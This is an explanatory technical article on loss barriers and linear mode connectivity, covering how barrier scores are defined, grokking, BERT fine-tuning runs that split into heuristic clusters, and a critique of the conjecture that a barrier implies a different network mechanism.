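# Loss barriers between training checkpoints as evidence that a neural network has changed its mechanism

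## Checkpoints, training transitions and how a loss barrier is measured

A loss barrier is a rise in a neural network's loss along the straight line between two settings of its weights. Researchers look for one by blending two trained copies of a network, weight by weight and in varying proportions, and measuring the loss of each blend. A barrier separates the copies if the blends in the middle perform clearly worse than the originals. Some researchers interpret a barrier between an earlier and a later state of one network as a sign that the network now computes its answers in a new way, but others dispute this interpretation.

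A neural network has anywhere from thousands to hundreds of billions of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for each input. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small random batch of examples at each step and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is a number that is large when the outputs are far from the right answers. Training loss is the loss on the examples that SGD uses, and test loss is the loss on examples that the researchers hold back. A network that has only memorised its training examples has a low training loss but may have a high test loss. One complete setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight, and a training run traces a path through that space.

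During training, the software saves checkpoints, each a copy of all the weights at one moment. Engineers keep them mainly to resume a run after something goes wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a run that saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. The first phase took 210,000 steps and 7.05 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so its checkpoints were about 8.4 billion tokens apart. A researcher studying such a run afterwards cannot see the values the weights took between checkpoints.

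Most measures of a network's behaviour change slowly during training. A transition is a short period when one of them changes much faster than before or after. The network may have reorganised itself, replacing one way of computing its answers with another. Or it may have been improving steadily, with the improvement showing up in the measure only after it crossed some threshold. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps, that the grader accepts only a fully correct solution, and that the network gets each step right or wrong independently. If its accuracy per step rises gradually from 70 to 95 per cent, the share of accepted solutions jumps from about 3 to about 60 per cent, even though nothing inside the network has changed abruptly.

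The standard example of a transition is grokking, in which a network generalises to unseen examples only long after it has fitted its training examples. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained small networks to classify whether two whole numbers between 0 and 47 have the same parity (both even or both odd). In one run, the network classified every training example correctly by epoch 375, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed at chance, 50 per cent, for thousands more epochs, then rose steeply and reached 95 per cent at about epoch 9,600. Only 105 of 1,000 runs on this task were this clean, meeting the criteria for a long plateau, a concentrated rise and high final accuracy. Grokking does not settle which explanation of transitions is right. On related tasks, researchers have found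 measures of internal progress that start to change well before test accuracy does, which favours the gradual account. But when Lin and Wang adapted one of these measures to the parity task, it began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did.

Loss barriers seem to offer a way to distinguish between the two explanations. If the network computes its answers the same way before and after the transition, only better afterward, then blending the weights of the two versions should give a network that still works passably. If the two versions have different mechanisms, meaning different ways of computing their answers, the blend may not carry out either one. This is an intuition, and much depends on how one measures the result.

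### Three ways to score the straight line

Call the two sets of weights θ₀ and θ₁. The linear path between them consists of the points

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ₀ + t · θ₁, with t running from 0 to 1.

At t = 0.25, each weight is three quarters of its value in the first network plus one quarter of its value in the second. Every θ(t) is a complete network with its own loss, L(θ(t)), although training did not produce the networks between the two endpoints. Researchers plot this loss against t and reduce the curve to a single number in one of three ways.

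Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, compare each point on the path with the average of the two endpoint losses, weighted in the same proportions as the blend:

weighted score = maximum over t of [ L(θ(t)) − (1 − t) · L(θ₀) − t · L(θ₁) ].

Many later studies, Lin and Wang's among them, use this definition. It replaced an earlier one by Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, who took the highest error rate anywhere on the path and subtracted the plain mean of the two endpoints. Written for losses, that is

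plain-mean score = maximum over t of L(θ(t)) − ½ · [ L(θ₀) + L(θ₁) ].

The plain mean is still in use. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give it as their definition, with the condition that the two networks have about the same loss. A stricter rule counts only a rise above the worse of the two networks:

higher-endpoint score = maximum over t of L(θ(t)) − the larger of L(θ₀) and L(θ₁).

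*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) defines a barrier in this way, with a small tolerance on top.

For two equally good networks the choice makes no difference. The weighted average, the plain mean and the higher endpoint are then the same number, so all three formulas subtract the same thing from the same peak. Across a transition the endpoints are far apart, and the scores separate. Take a path on which the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.4:

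| t | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the path | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weighted average of the endpoint losses | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

The loss goes down at every step from left to right, yet the weighted score is 0.3, at t = 0.25, and the plain-mean score is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. The higher-endpoint score is 2.0 − 2.0 = 0.

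The 0.8 is half the difference between the endpoint losses, and any curve that falls from 2.0 to 0.4 without rising gets the same figure, whatever its shape. Entezari and colleagues gave a similar reason for changing the formula so that a loss that changes linearly between the endpoints has no barrier. But their weighted score is positive whenever the loss is slow to start falling. If the loss stayed at 2.0 until t = 0.9 and then dropped to 0.4, the weighted score would be 1.44, even though the loss never rose. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (Frankle, 2020) found similar behavior in real networks. It measured the loss along the line from the untrained to the fully trained state of several image classifiers, and in the larger ones the loss stayed near its starting value for most or all of the line.

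The higher-endpoint score avoids both of these false alarms, but it misses real humps. If the five losses were instead 2.0, 0.5, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the loss would rise by 1.0 in the first half of the path, yet the three scores would still be 0.3, 0.8 and 0. Two other definitions would detect this rise. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, count any increase in loss along the path as a barrier. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, define the convexity gap as the highest barrier on any sub-segment of the line. For checkpoints on opposite sides of a transition, a score is nearly impossible to interpret without the loss curve.

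The scores also depend on which loss is used. In grokking, the network fits its training examples both before and after the transition, so both training losses are close to zero and the three scores nearly agree. The test losses differ widely, so scores based on them can differ as they do in the example. The number of points sampled along the line matters too. Frankle used 100 and Lin and Wang used 51. *AlphaWiSE* (2026), which studies models that learn a series of tasks, used 11. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which studies language models, used only five, including the endpoints, and so could have missed a narrow peak. Entezari and colleagues reported only the midpoint after checking that it came within 0.0001 of the full maximum, but their pairs were networks trained in the same way to similar quality. In the table above, the midpoint is 0.1 below the weighted average,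 so measuring only there would show no barrier.

### Straight and curved connection

Two trained networks may be joined by a low-loss curve even when the straight line between them has a high barrier. Mode connectivity is the existence of any low-loss path between the two, straight or curved. They are linearly connected only if the barrier on the straight line is near zero.

The distinction dates from early 2018, when two groups independently found curved low-loss paths between trained networks. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks trained on the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10, test error rose to 90 per cent, the rate for random guessing. They then placed a third point between the two networks,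 joined it to each by a straight segment, and trained only that point. At each step they picked a random position on the path and moved the third point to lower the loss there. Training loss and test error stayed almost constant along the finished path, which had only one bend.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reached the same result with a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones and adjusted each intermediate network to lower its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain so that it could not slide back to either end. The loss along the resulting paths was essentially flat. They concluded that good solutions are better pictured as points on one connected surface than as the floors of separate valleys.

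Later work has extended the finding. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) proves that if two fully connected networks tolerate a certain kind of noise, a path of ten straight segments joins them, and the loss along it is never much higher than at the worse endpoint. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) built such paths for an image generator and for a model that matches images with text.

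Low-loss curves are therefore too easy to find to distinguish one kind of network from another. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) measures only straight lines, partly because curves may trivially connect most or all trained networks. A low-loss curve also doesn't show that the networks along it are alike. When Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40 per cent of the way along the curve, the pair did as well as two independently trained networks. This would be impossible if the second network merely repeated the first, so the function had changed a good deal even though the loss stayed flat.

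Some studies of grokking use "barrier" in a sense closer to the barrier along a curved path. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes grokking as an escape from a trapped state, and one of its barrier heights, about 0.003, is for the lowest-loss route out. Heights of this kind are not comparable with straight-line barrier heights, because the straight line is only one possible route and its peak loss may be far higher than the best route's, though never lower.

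### One run before and after, or two sibling runs

Papers often conflate two comparisons that address different questions. One measures the loss along the straight line in weight space between a checkpoint before a run's transition and a checkpoint after it. The other measures the loss along the line between two networks trained separately from copies of the same checkpoint.

Frankle's 2020 study compares checkpoints from a single run. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe had reported in 2015 that the loss falls smoothly along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones, though *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) later showed that this pattern is unstable under changes in the training set-up. Frankle moved the starting point of the line to later moments in training. In two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the line crossed a barrier when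 it started from checkpoints between about step 16 of 62,560 and step 2,000 in one network or step 8,000 in the other. In a larger network, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, barriers appeared for checkpoints from about step 256 to step 50,000 of 112,590. Because a barrier separated almost any early checkpoint from the final weights in these classifiers, its presence could not identify a single moment of change.

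Vlaar and Frankle concluded that the shape of the loss along the path from the start to the end of training is not a reliable guide to how well the network ends up performing. Training a classifier that had already learned from other images gave a path without a barrier and better test accuracy, but training on less data could also give a path without a barrier, with worse accuracy.

Some papers still use barriers to draw conclusions about a network's internals. *FreeMOCA* (2026) studies a malware classifier as it learns a sequence of tasks. On one dataset, the barrier between its first two solutions was 0.26, which the paper interprets as a sign of "substantial feature reorganization". But the data also changed between the two solutions, and the barrier alone cannot show how much of the 0.26 comes from new features.

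The sibling comparison goes back to Frankle and colleagues. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different random orderings and distortions of the same data. Then they measured the barrier between the two finished networks, counting a rise in error of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. The result shows how far the first k steps had settled the outcome. Other experiments make the copies differ in other ways. Kwok and colleagues keep the data order identical and add one small disturbance to the weights of one copy. Lin and Wang copy the optimiser's internal state and the random-number generator along with the weights, then change how strongly training pulls one copy's weights towards zero for a limited time. Networks with a common origin can still have a barrier between them, as *AlphaWiSE* points out, so researchers have to measure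 it each time.

Neither comparison can replace the other. If every sibling goes through the same transition in the same way, there might be a high barrier between the checkpoints before and after it but none between the finished siblings. Siblings could also end on opposite sides of a barrier even though none of them went through an abrupt change. The choice of formula matters more when comparing checkpoints across a transition. The three formulas agree for siblings, which usually finish about equally good, but they can disagree for checkpoints from before and after a transition, which are unequal almost by definition.

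Researchers disagree about what a barrier reveals about mechanism. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) define a mechanism as the set of input features a network relies on, and hold that a barrier between two networks shows that their mechanisms differ. Juneja and colleagues, who study the heuristics that text classifiers follow, report evidence that supports this view. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) instead attribute barriers to the arbitrary order of a network's neurons and to a loss of variation in the activations of networks made by interpolating between two sets of weights. A third position is that a network can change how it computes its answers without a barrier, meaning that the loss stays low all along the line from its old weights to its new ones.

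## Fine-tuned language models that fall into separate basins and follow different heuristics

The first strong evidence that a barrier can indicate a difference in mechanism came from text classifiers. Juneja and colleagues (2022; ICLR 2023) fine-tuned many copies of BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset for one task. Researchers expected the copies to end up in one basin, a region whose networks are all linearly connected. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang had reported this for image classifiers in 2020, and some papers still treat their finding as a law. For example, *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* states it as a theorem that holds even when the copies learn different tasks.

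The BERT classifiers are a counterexample. Some pairs had a loss barrier between them, and these barriers divided the models into groups that made different mistakes. In this study, a mechanism is a heuristic, or rule of thumb, that the researchers inferred from a model's answers to specially built test questions. They did not trace the computation inside the network.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

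The study used three datasets. In MNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it has to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. In CoLA, it has to decide whether a sentence from the linguistics literature is acceptable English. Juneja and colleagues trained 100 models on QQP and 48 on CoLA, and took 100 MNLI models from an earlier study by McCoy, Min and Linzen. On MNLI and QQP, the models differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the classifier head, the small last layer that turns BERT's output into a label. On CoLA, only the order differed.

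A model can get many MNLI pairs right by answering "implies" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. The diagnostic dataset HANS contains pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, its lexical overlap part pairs "The doctor advised the president" with "The president advised the doctor". The first does not imply the second, but a model that treats a sentence as an unordered set of words cannot distinguish them. Another part tests the constituent heuristic, which accepts any hypothesis that forms a grammatical unit of the premise. A model that uses this heuristic labels "The actor ran" as implied by "If the artist slept, the actor ran". PAWS-QQP tests for reliance on lexical overlap in questions, with pairs such as "How are noble gases stable?" and "How are stable gases noble?"

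The MNLI models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs but differed widely on the lexical overlap examples in HANS. Juneja and colleagues took the five best models on lexical overlap, which they call generalising models, and the five worst, which they call heuristic models. They interpolated between the weights of pairs of these models in steps of one tenth and measured the loss at each step on 512 held-out MNLI examples. The loss fell slightly in the middle when both models came from the same group, but rose when one was generalising and the other heuristic. The researchers used HANS only to choose the models, so the barrier revealed a difference on ordinary examples that accuracy on such examples hardly shows.

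They also checked whether the barriers came from the arbitrary order of the neurons. They used a permutation alignment algorithm, which reorders one network's neurons to match another's, and found that the neurons within each attention head (a component that moves information between words) were already aligned. The algorithm could still have missed a better reordering.

### The convexity gap and the two clusters

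To compare all the models and not just the extremes, Juneja and colleagues needed one number per pair. They preferred the convexity gap to the weighted score, which can miss a hump even between two equally good networks. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.40, 0.30, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.40. No point lies above the average of the endpoints, so the weighted score is 0. But a network at the second point would have to climb by 0.08 to reach the fourth. The convexity gap registers this climb because it covers every stretch of the line:

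convexity gap(θ₀, θ₁) = maximum over all points P and Q on the line from θ₀ to θ₁ of weighted score(P, Q).

In the example it is 0.08. The whole line counts as one of the stretches, so the gap is never smaller than the weighted score.

The choice follows from what the researchers wanted a basin to be, namely a region in which any two models can reach the same low point along straight lines without the loss rising on the way. They call a convex region S an ε-convex basin if, for any networks w₁, …, wₙ in S and any non-negative proportions α₁, …, αₙ that add up to 1,

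L(α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ) ≤ ε + α₁L(w₁) + … + αₙL(wₙ).

The convexity gap between two networks in such a basin is at most ε. S is convex, so it contains the whole line segment between them. Applying the inequality to the two ends of any stretch of that segment limits the weighted score there to ε. The converse does not hold, since the loss on the plane through three generalising models had a low hump in the middle even though the lines joining them had almost no barriers.

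Juneja and colleagues applied spectral clustering to the gaps between every pair of models. The method places models with small gaps between them close together in a new space, then splits them into clusters there. Each model's position is its distance from the centre of one cluster minus its distance from the centre of the other. For the MNLI models, this position had a correlation of 0.67 with accuracy on lexical overlap (the sign depends only on which cluster comes first). Using barrier height instead of the gap gave a correlation of 0.50 and less distinct clusters. For the QQP models, position had a correlation of 0.64 with the PAWS-QQP score.

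The study also tested a rival explanation based on sharpness, the amount by which the loss can rise when the weights move a very short way in the worst direction. If the models that follow heuristics were in narrower minima, the loss would rise along straight lines leading out of them for that reason alone. Sharpness had a correlation of only 0.24 with accuracy on lexical overlap. Position in the clusters accounts for about 45 per cent of the variance in this accuracy between models, and sharpness for about 6 per cent.

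The table gives each cluster's average scores. The last column shows how far the smaller cluster's best model fell below the larger cluster's average, in standard deviations of the larger cluster. F1 and MCC are accuracy measures that account for uneven numbers of examples per label.

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Best of smaller cluster below larger cluster's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
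| MNLI, ordinary pairs (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% | 1.0 |
| HANS lexical overlap (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% | 1.3 |
| QQP, ordinary pairs (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 5.0 |
| PAWS-QQP (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 | 0.6 |
| CoLA, same sources as training (MCC) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.06 |
| CoLA, new sources (MCC) | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.6 |

On MNLI, the smaller cluster holds 12 of the 100 models. The others are called "generalising", but they average only 30 per cent on the lexical overlap pairs, where random guessing would get 50. They also have a shortcut of their own. They tend to do worse than the smaller cluster on the constituent part of HANS, which suggests that they use grammatical structure but rely on it too much. So models in both basins are flawed, but those in the smaller cluster mostly ignore syntax.

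The CoLA result is much weaker. One model out of 48 accounted for all the substantial gaps, and it was also the best on sentences from new sources. Juneja and colleagues say the second cluster there probably appeared by chance.

### Runs that settle and runs that drift

Juneja and colleagues also compared the 100 QQP runs with one another during training, at steps 15,000 and 25,000, and at the end, step 34,110. Models deep inside either cluster moved closer to its centre as training went on. Heuristic models near the boundary moved towards the generalising cluster, and some joined it. The researchers conclude that the basins are separate minima that can trap a training run, and that one could predict a model's final heuristic well before training ends.

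If a basin traps a training run, a run that changes its heuristic late would have to cross a loss barrier, and a barrier between its earlier and later checkpoints would be a natural sign of the change. But the models that switched clusters were near the boundary, and the gaps did not tie them firmly to either cluster, so they may have switched where barriers were low. The plot of these movements also gives only each model's final PAWS-QQP score, so it does not show whether a model's answers changed as it switched.

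All three checkpoints come from the last 56 per cent of training, when most models had presumably already settled into a basin. Google's fine-tuning script also lowers the learning rate steadily after a short warm-up, which makes large late moves less likely whether or not there is a barrier. Every line in the study connects two separately fine-tuned models. Supporting a claim about transitions within one model would require the loss along the line from a switching model's checkpoint at step 15,000 to its own final weights, which Juneja and colleagues did not report.

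### How closely the basins match the heuristics

Cluster membership is a matter of degree. Generalising models near the boundary behave a little more like heuristic models than the rest of their cluster does, and some gaps within clusters are as large as some gaps between them. The gaps are also modest. The largest that Juneja and colleagues plotted are about 0.16 on MNLI and 0.35 on QQP, whereas guessing evenly among MNLI's three labels gives a loss of about 1.1.

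A more serious problem is that the clusters also differ in ordinary performance. A model's position correlated at 0.74 with its MNLI accuracy and at 0.86 with its ordinary QQP score, in each case more strongly than with the diagnostic score. A sceptic could say that the clusters separate better training runs from slightly worse ones, and that the difference on the diagnostic sets is a by-product. Juneja and colleagues reply in an appendix that the clusters separate more cleanly on lexical overlap than on ordinary MNLI pairs (1.3 standard deviations against 1.0 in the table). They add that models which avoid the constituent heuristic tend to be worse at MNLI, so general quality can't explain the whole pattern.

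The reply is somewhat convincing for MNLI, but the same measure gives the opposite result for QQP, with 5.0 standard deviations on ordinary pairs and 0.6 on PAWS-QQP. The researchers concede that the heuristic behind PAWS-QQP may not correctly describe what separates the QQP clusters. They also note that they computed ordinary scores and convexity gaps from the same validation data, which could inflate the correlation between the two.

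They repeated the MNLI analysis with gaps in the training loss, and the correlation with lexical overlap was 0.70, slightly higher than before. This check is useful because a barrier may not show up in the test loss. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes networks with a clear barrier on training data but none on test data, probably because interpolating between them undid some of their overfitting.

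The barrier may not be the best geometric predictor of how a model generalises. When Juneja and colleagues clustered the models by distance in weight space alone, the correlation was 0.60 for lexical overlap and 0.85 for PAWS-QQP. On QQP, then, the distance between two models is more informative than the loss between them. Juneja and colleagues suggest that basins might force the models apart and that the distance might then determine how the models generalise. They also found that distance and gap are related differently within clusters and between them, which counts against the idea that the gap only reflects distance.

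These correlations don't show that being in a basin causes a model to use a heuristic. Juneja and colleagues came closest to an intervention when they changed the training procedure, first training only the classifier head with the rest of BERT frozen, then fine-tuning the whole network. Most of the gaps shrank and the clusters nearly disappeared. If barriers and heuristics were closely linked, the models' scores on lexical overlap should also have become much more alike, but the distribution of scores shifted only slightly.

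This pattern does not hold for all models. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but a longer pre-training, and its fine-tuned versions scored roughly 70 to 80 per cent on lexical overlap. The gaps between them were about as large as those between the BERT models, yet they formed no clear clusters. Barriers also varied with model size. In the smallest BERT version, they appeared even between models from the same end of the ranking, while in the largest they were absent even between the best and the worst. Researchers therefore can't use the size of a gap to tell whether two models follow different heuristics unless they also compare other models of the same kind.

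Papers that cite the main result rarely mention these exceptions. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as a general rule that language models without a linear connection generalise differently. The RoBERTa models are hard to reconcile with that rule, or with the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues that a lack of linear connection implies different mechanisms. Both claims could still be true if the RoBERTa models differ in some behaviour that HANS doesn't test, but then HANS would no longer be the evidence for them.

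### Later tests

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, examined the same 100 MNLI models by another method. They took the ten best and ten worst on lexical overlap, cut each network at some layer, and joined the lower part of one to the upper part of another. Joins in the early layers barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. Joins above about three quarters of the network's depth reduced it considerably when one part came from a generalising model and the other from a heuristic one, but barely at all when both came from the same group. They also compared the models' internal activity statistically and found the difference in the same late layers. This confirms that the two groups differ internally as well as in their answers, but because both studies used the same models, the result cannot show how common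 such groups are.

Evidence from other fine-tuned models is mixed. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on two other text tasks and found that pairs of models with higher barriers between them also differed more in their internal activity. They did not find that more pre-training always makes fine-tuning more stable, which complicates the suggestion by Juneja and colleagues that RoBERTa lacks clusters because it was pre-trained for longer.

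Several studies from late 2026 found little or no barrier between sibling models. *Altair-Nidhogg*, a study of model merging, compared two seeds of the same text encoder under each of two training recipes. The accuracy barrier was 0.7 percentage points for one pair and 0.1 for the other, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a few examples per class and found no barrier between any pair of seeds on three datasets.

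In *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) fine-tuned three language models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. For each model, they followed a straight line in parameter space from an adapter trained on English data to one trained on the same data in another language, and measured accuracy in that other language. On sentence implication, the kind of task in MNLI, on which BERT had split, accuracy stayed almost flat along the line. In mathematics, all four pairs failed their test of connection, but a pair also fails this test if accuracy climbs steadily from the English end to the other. Only two of the four had a dip in the middle. The adapters differed in training language and not just in seed, and Lee and colleagues did not test them for heuristics,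 so a flat line doesn't show that both adapters solve the task in the same way.

Whether the fine-tuning seed matters may depend on the pre-trained model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained 278 small networks on questions about the positions of cities, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned them on a new task about angles. Accuracy on combinations of cities that fine-tuning had not covered ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. When they fine-tuned seven of the networks again with fourteen different data orders each, strong and weak networks performed consistently, and only borderline networks varied much. Yang and Park did not measure barriers, but if language models behave the same way, the split in BERT could have occurred because the pre-trained model happened to be borderline for these tasks, and other models would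 show no such split.

It is also hard to say what it means for two of these models to have different mechanisms. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and removed attention heads to find smaller networks that still did the task. With half of the components removed, these networks stayed within 3 per cent of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from 4 to 50 per cent. All of them shared nine heads, which also appeared in the sparser networks that relied only on heuristics. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences.

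The same nine heads were already in place at the checkpoint just before the full model began to generalise. As its HANS accuracy rose, more components were needed to reproduce its behaviour, whereas a compact general solution that replaced the shortcut would be expected to need fewer. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed the heuristic heads from the finished model, its accuracy on HANS dropped sharply. In this model, generalisation came from new heads that use the output of the old ones. By the standard of Juneja and colleagues, the model has a new mechanism because it switched heuristics, but judged by its internal circuits, it has kept the old mechanism and added to it. Bhaskar and colleagues did not measure the loss between the earlier and later checkpoints, so it remains unknown whether such an addition produces a barrier.

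## The conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms

Whether the BERT model that Bhaskar and colleagues studied acquired a new mechanism depends on how "mechanism" is defined, so anyone who claims that barriers reveal mechanisms has to define the term first. Lubana and colleagues treat a mechanism as the set of input features a network relies on. They define this formally and base their conjecture about barriers on that definition.

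### Mechanisms as sets of invariances

Suppose that in a collection of labelled photographs, every dog stands on grass and every fish swims in water. One classifier could label all the photographs correctly from the shape of the animal, and another from the background, but the two would label a photograph of a dog in water differently.

To express this difference mathematically, Lubana and colleagues assume that a list of hidden variables z = (z₁, …, zₘ) generates each image and its label, with one variable for the shape, one for the background, and so on. They also assume that the variables are independent and that each image corresponds to exactly one list. A unit intervention sets one variable zᵢ to a chosen value α and leaves the others unchanged. The altered list then generates a counterfactual image, such as the same dog in water. Doing this for every image in a dataset D gives a counterfactual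 dataset, D(zᵢ = α), whose images keep their original labels. Independence is an idealisation, since a background is only useful as a shortcut if it is correlated with the label.

A network with weights θ is invariant to interventions on zᵢ if they do not raise its loss:

L(θ; D) = average over α of L(θ; D(zᵢ = α)).

Let I(θ) be the set of interventions to which the network with parameters θ is invariant. Two networks are mechanistically similar if I(θ₁) = I(θ₂). The shape classifier is invariant to changes of background but not of shape, and the reverse is true of the background classifier, so they are mechanistically dissimilar.

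Mechanistic connectivity is stricter than mode connectivity. It requires a path between two networks with no barrier on any of the counterfactual datasets, so that every network on the path has the same invariances. No such path can connect the shape classifier to the background classifier, because the networks on any path between them must start to depend on the background at some point, even if the ordinary loss stays low throughout.

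Testing one feature at a time can miss a network's reliance on several features together. For example, a network might take a majority vote among three features, each of which indicates the label. Randomising any one feature leaves two correct votes, so by the definition the network uses none of the three, yet it fails if two of them are random. Lubana and colleagues argue that testing features separately is enough, because a network that is invariant to each of two interventions must also be invariant to both at once. But their proof applies one invariance to images that the other intervention has already altered, and the definition only covers images from the original dataset.

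### What the conjecture allows one to infer

A minimiser is a network whose loss on a given dataset is below some small threshold. The conjecture is that if two minimisers for the same dataset cannot be linearly connected, up to architectural symmetries, then they must be mechanistically dissimilar.

Architectural symmetries are changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged, such as reordering the neurons, or multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant. Lubana and colleagues allow only for reordering. They reason that reordered starting weights are exactly as likely as the original ones, so training is equally likely to reach a solution or its reordered version, but it reaches very few of the rescaled versions.

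The words "cannot be" make the conjecture hard to apply. Someone who observes a barrier has to show that no permutation removes it, and finding the best permutation is computationally intractable for networks of realistic size. Lubana and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that matches neurons with similar activity one layer at a time, so it can miss a permutation that would remove the barrier.

The contrapositive of the conjecture is that if two minimisers have the same invariances, some permutation makes them linearly connected. The conjecture rules out only one of the four possible combinations, in which the minimisers have the same invariances but no permutation linearly connects them.

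| | Barrier under every permutation | No barrier under some permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Same invariances | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Different invariances | Allowed | Allowed |

If there is no barrier between two networks, their mechanisms may be the same or different. Lubana and colleagues concede that mechanistically dissimilar networks can be linearly connected.

Some later papers misstate the conjecture. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, study methods that remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model. They cite Lubana and colleagues for the claim that stronger linear connectivity indicates more similar mechanisms, which the conjecture does not support. Their own results give a reason for caution. Along one path between two unlearned language models, the forgetting and retention scores barely changed,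 but a measure of privacy leakage swung between −100 and +100. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), states the implication in the right direction but says that research has demonstrated it. Lubana and colleagues use the same word in their abstract, but they present the claim as a conjecture in the body of the paper.

### What they prove

The proof covers a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, whose output is the average of the neurons' activity:

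f(x) = (1/N) · [ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(w_N·x) ],

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The task is to sort inputs into two classes. Several attributes of the input each predict the class perfectly, but some are more complex than others. For the simplest attribute, one threshold separates the classes. For a more complex one, the classes alternate along a series of bands.

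Suppose two such networks fit the data perfectly and are linearly connected. The output for each training example must then stay constant along the line between them. Each neuron's input changes at a constant rate along this line, so the graph of its output is straight if the neuron stays on or stays off, and bends upward if it switches. Every neuron contributes to the network's output with the same positive weight, so the bends can't cancel, and no neuron can switch. Corresponding neurons in the two networks must therefore be active on the same examples.

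The next step relies on earlier research on simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find networks that use only the simplest predictive attribute. Lubana and colleagues argue that if two networks use attributes of different complexity, their neurons are active on different shares of the examples, so no permutation of one network's neurons can match the other's. They conclude that such networks cannot be linearly connected.

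This theorem proves a version of the conjecture's converse, that different mechanisms imply a barrier, although Lubana and colleagues present it as verifying the conjecture in a simplified setting. It also depends on the output weights being equal and positive. In an ordinary network some output weights are negative, so an upward bend from one neuron can cancel a downward bend from another.

Lubana and colleagues give a shorter argument for the conjecture itself, that a barrier implies different mechanisms. If corresponding neurons are active on the same examples, the output changes linearly between the two networks and the loss stays at zero. This is correct, but they don't show that networks with the same invariances have matching neurons. They measure the match by comparing the share of neurons active on each example, and equal shares do not guarantee that the neurons correspond.

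The conjecture can fail even for networks with two neurons. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, and let the correct output always be 1. Network A has the weights (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so it computes |x₁|. Network B has the weights (0, 2) and (0, −2), so it computes |x₂|. Both are right on all four inputs, so changing x₁ or x₂ never raises their loss, and they have the same invariances. Each has exactly one active neuron on every input. But the network halfway between them computes ½|x₁ + x₂|, which is 0 when the signs differ. Swapping B's neurons first gives ½|x₁ − x₂| instead, which is 0 when the signs agree. The mean squared error at the midpoint is 0.5 in both cases.

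So the conjecture fails if it is meant to cover every minimiser. Lubana and colleagues focus on minimisers that SGD finds, and a task with only one answer is weak evidence about those. Still, the example shows that the conjecture needs experimental support. It also has a barrier between two networks that compute their answers differently, because A uses only x₁ and B uses only x₂, even though the definition classes them as similar.

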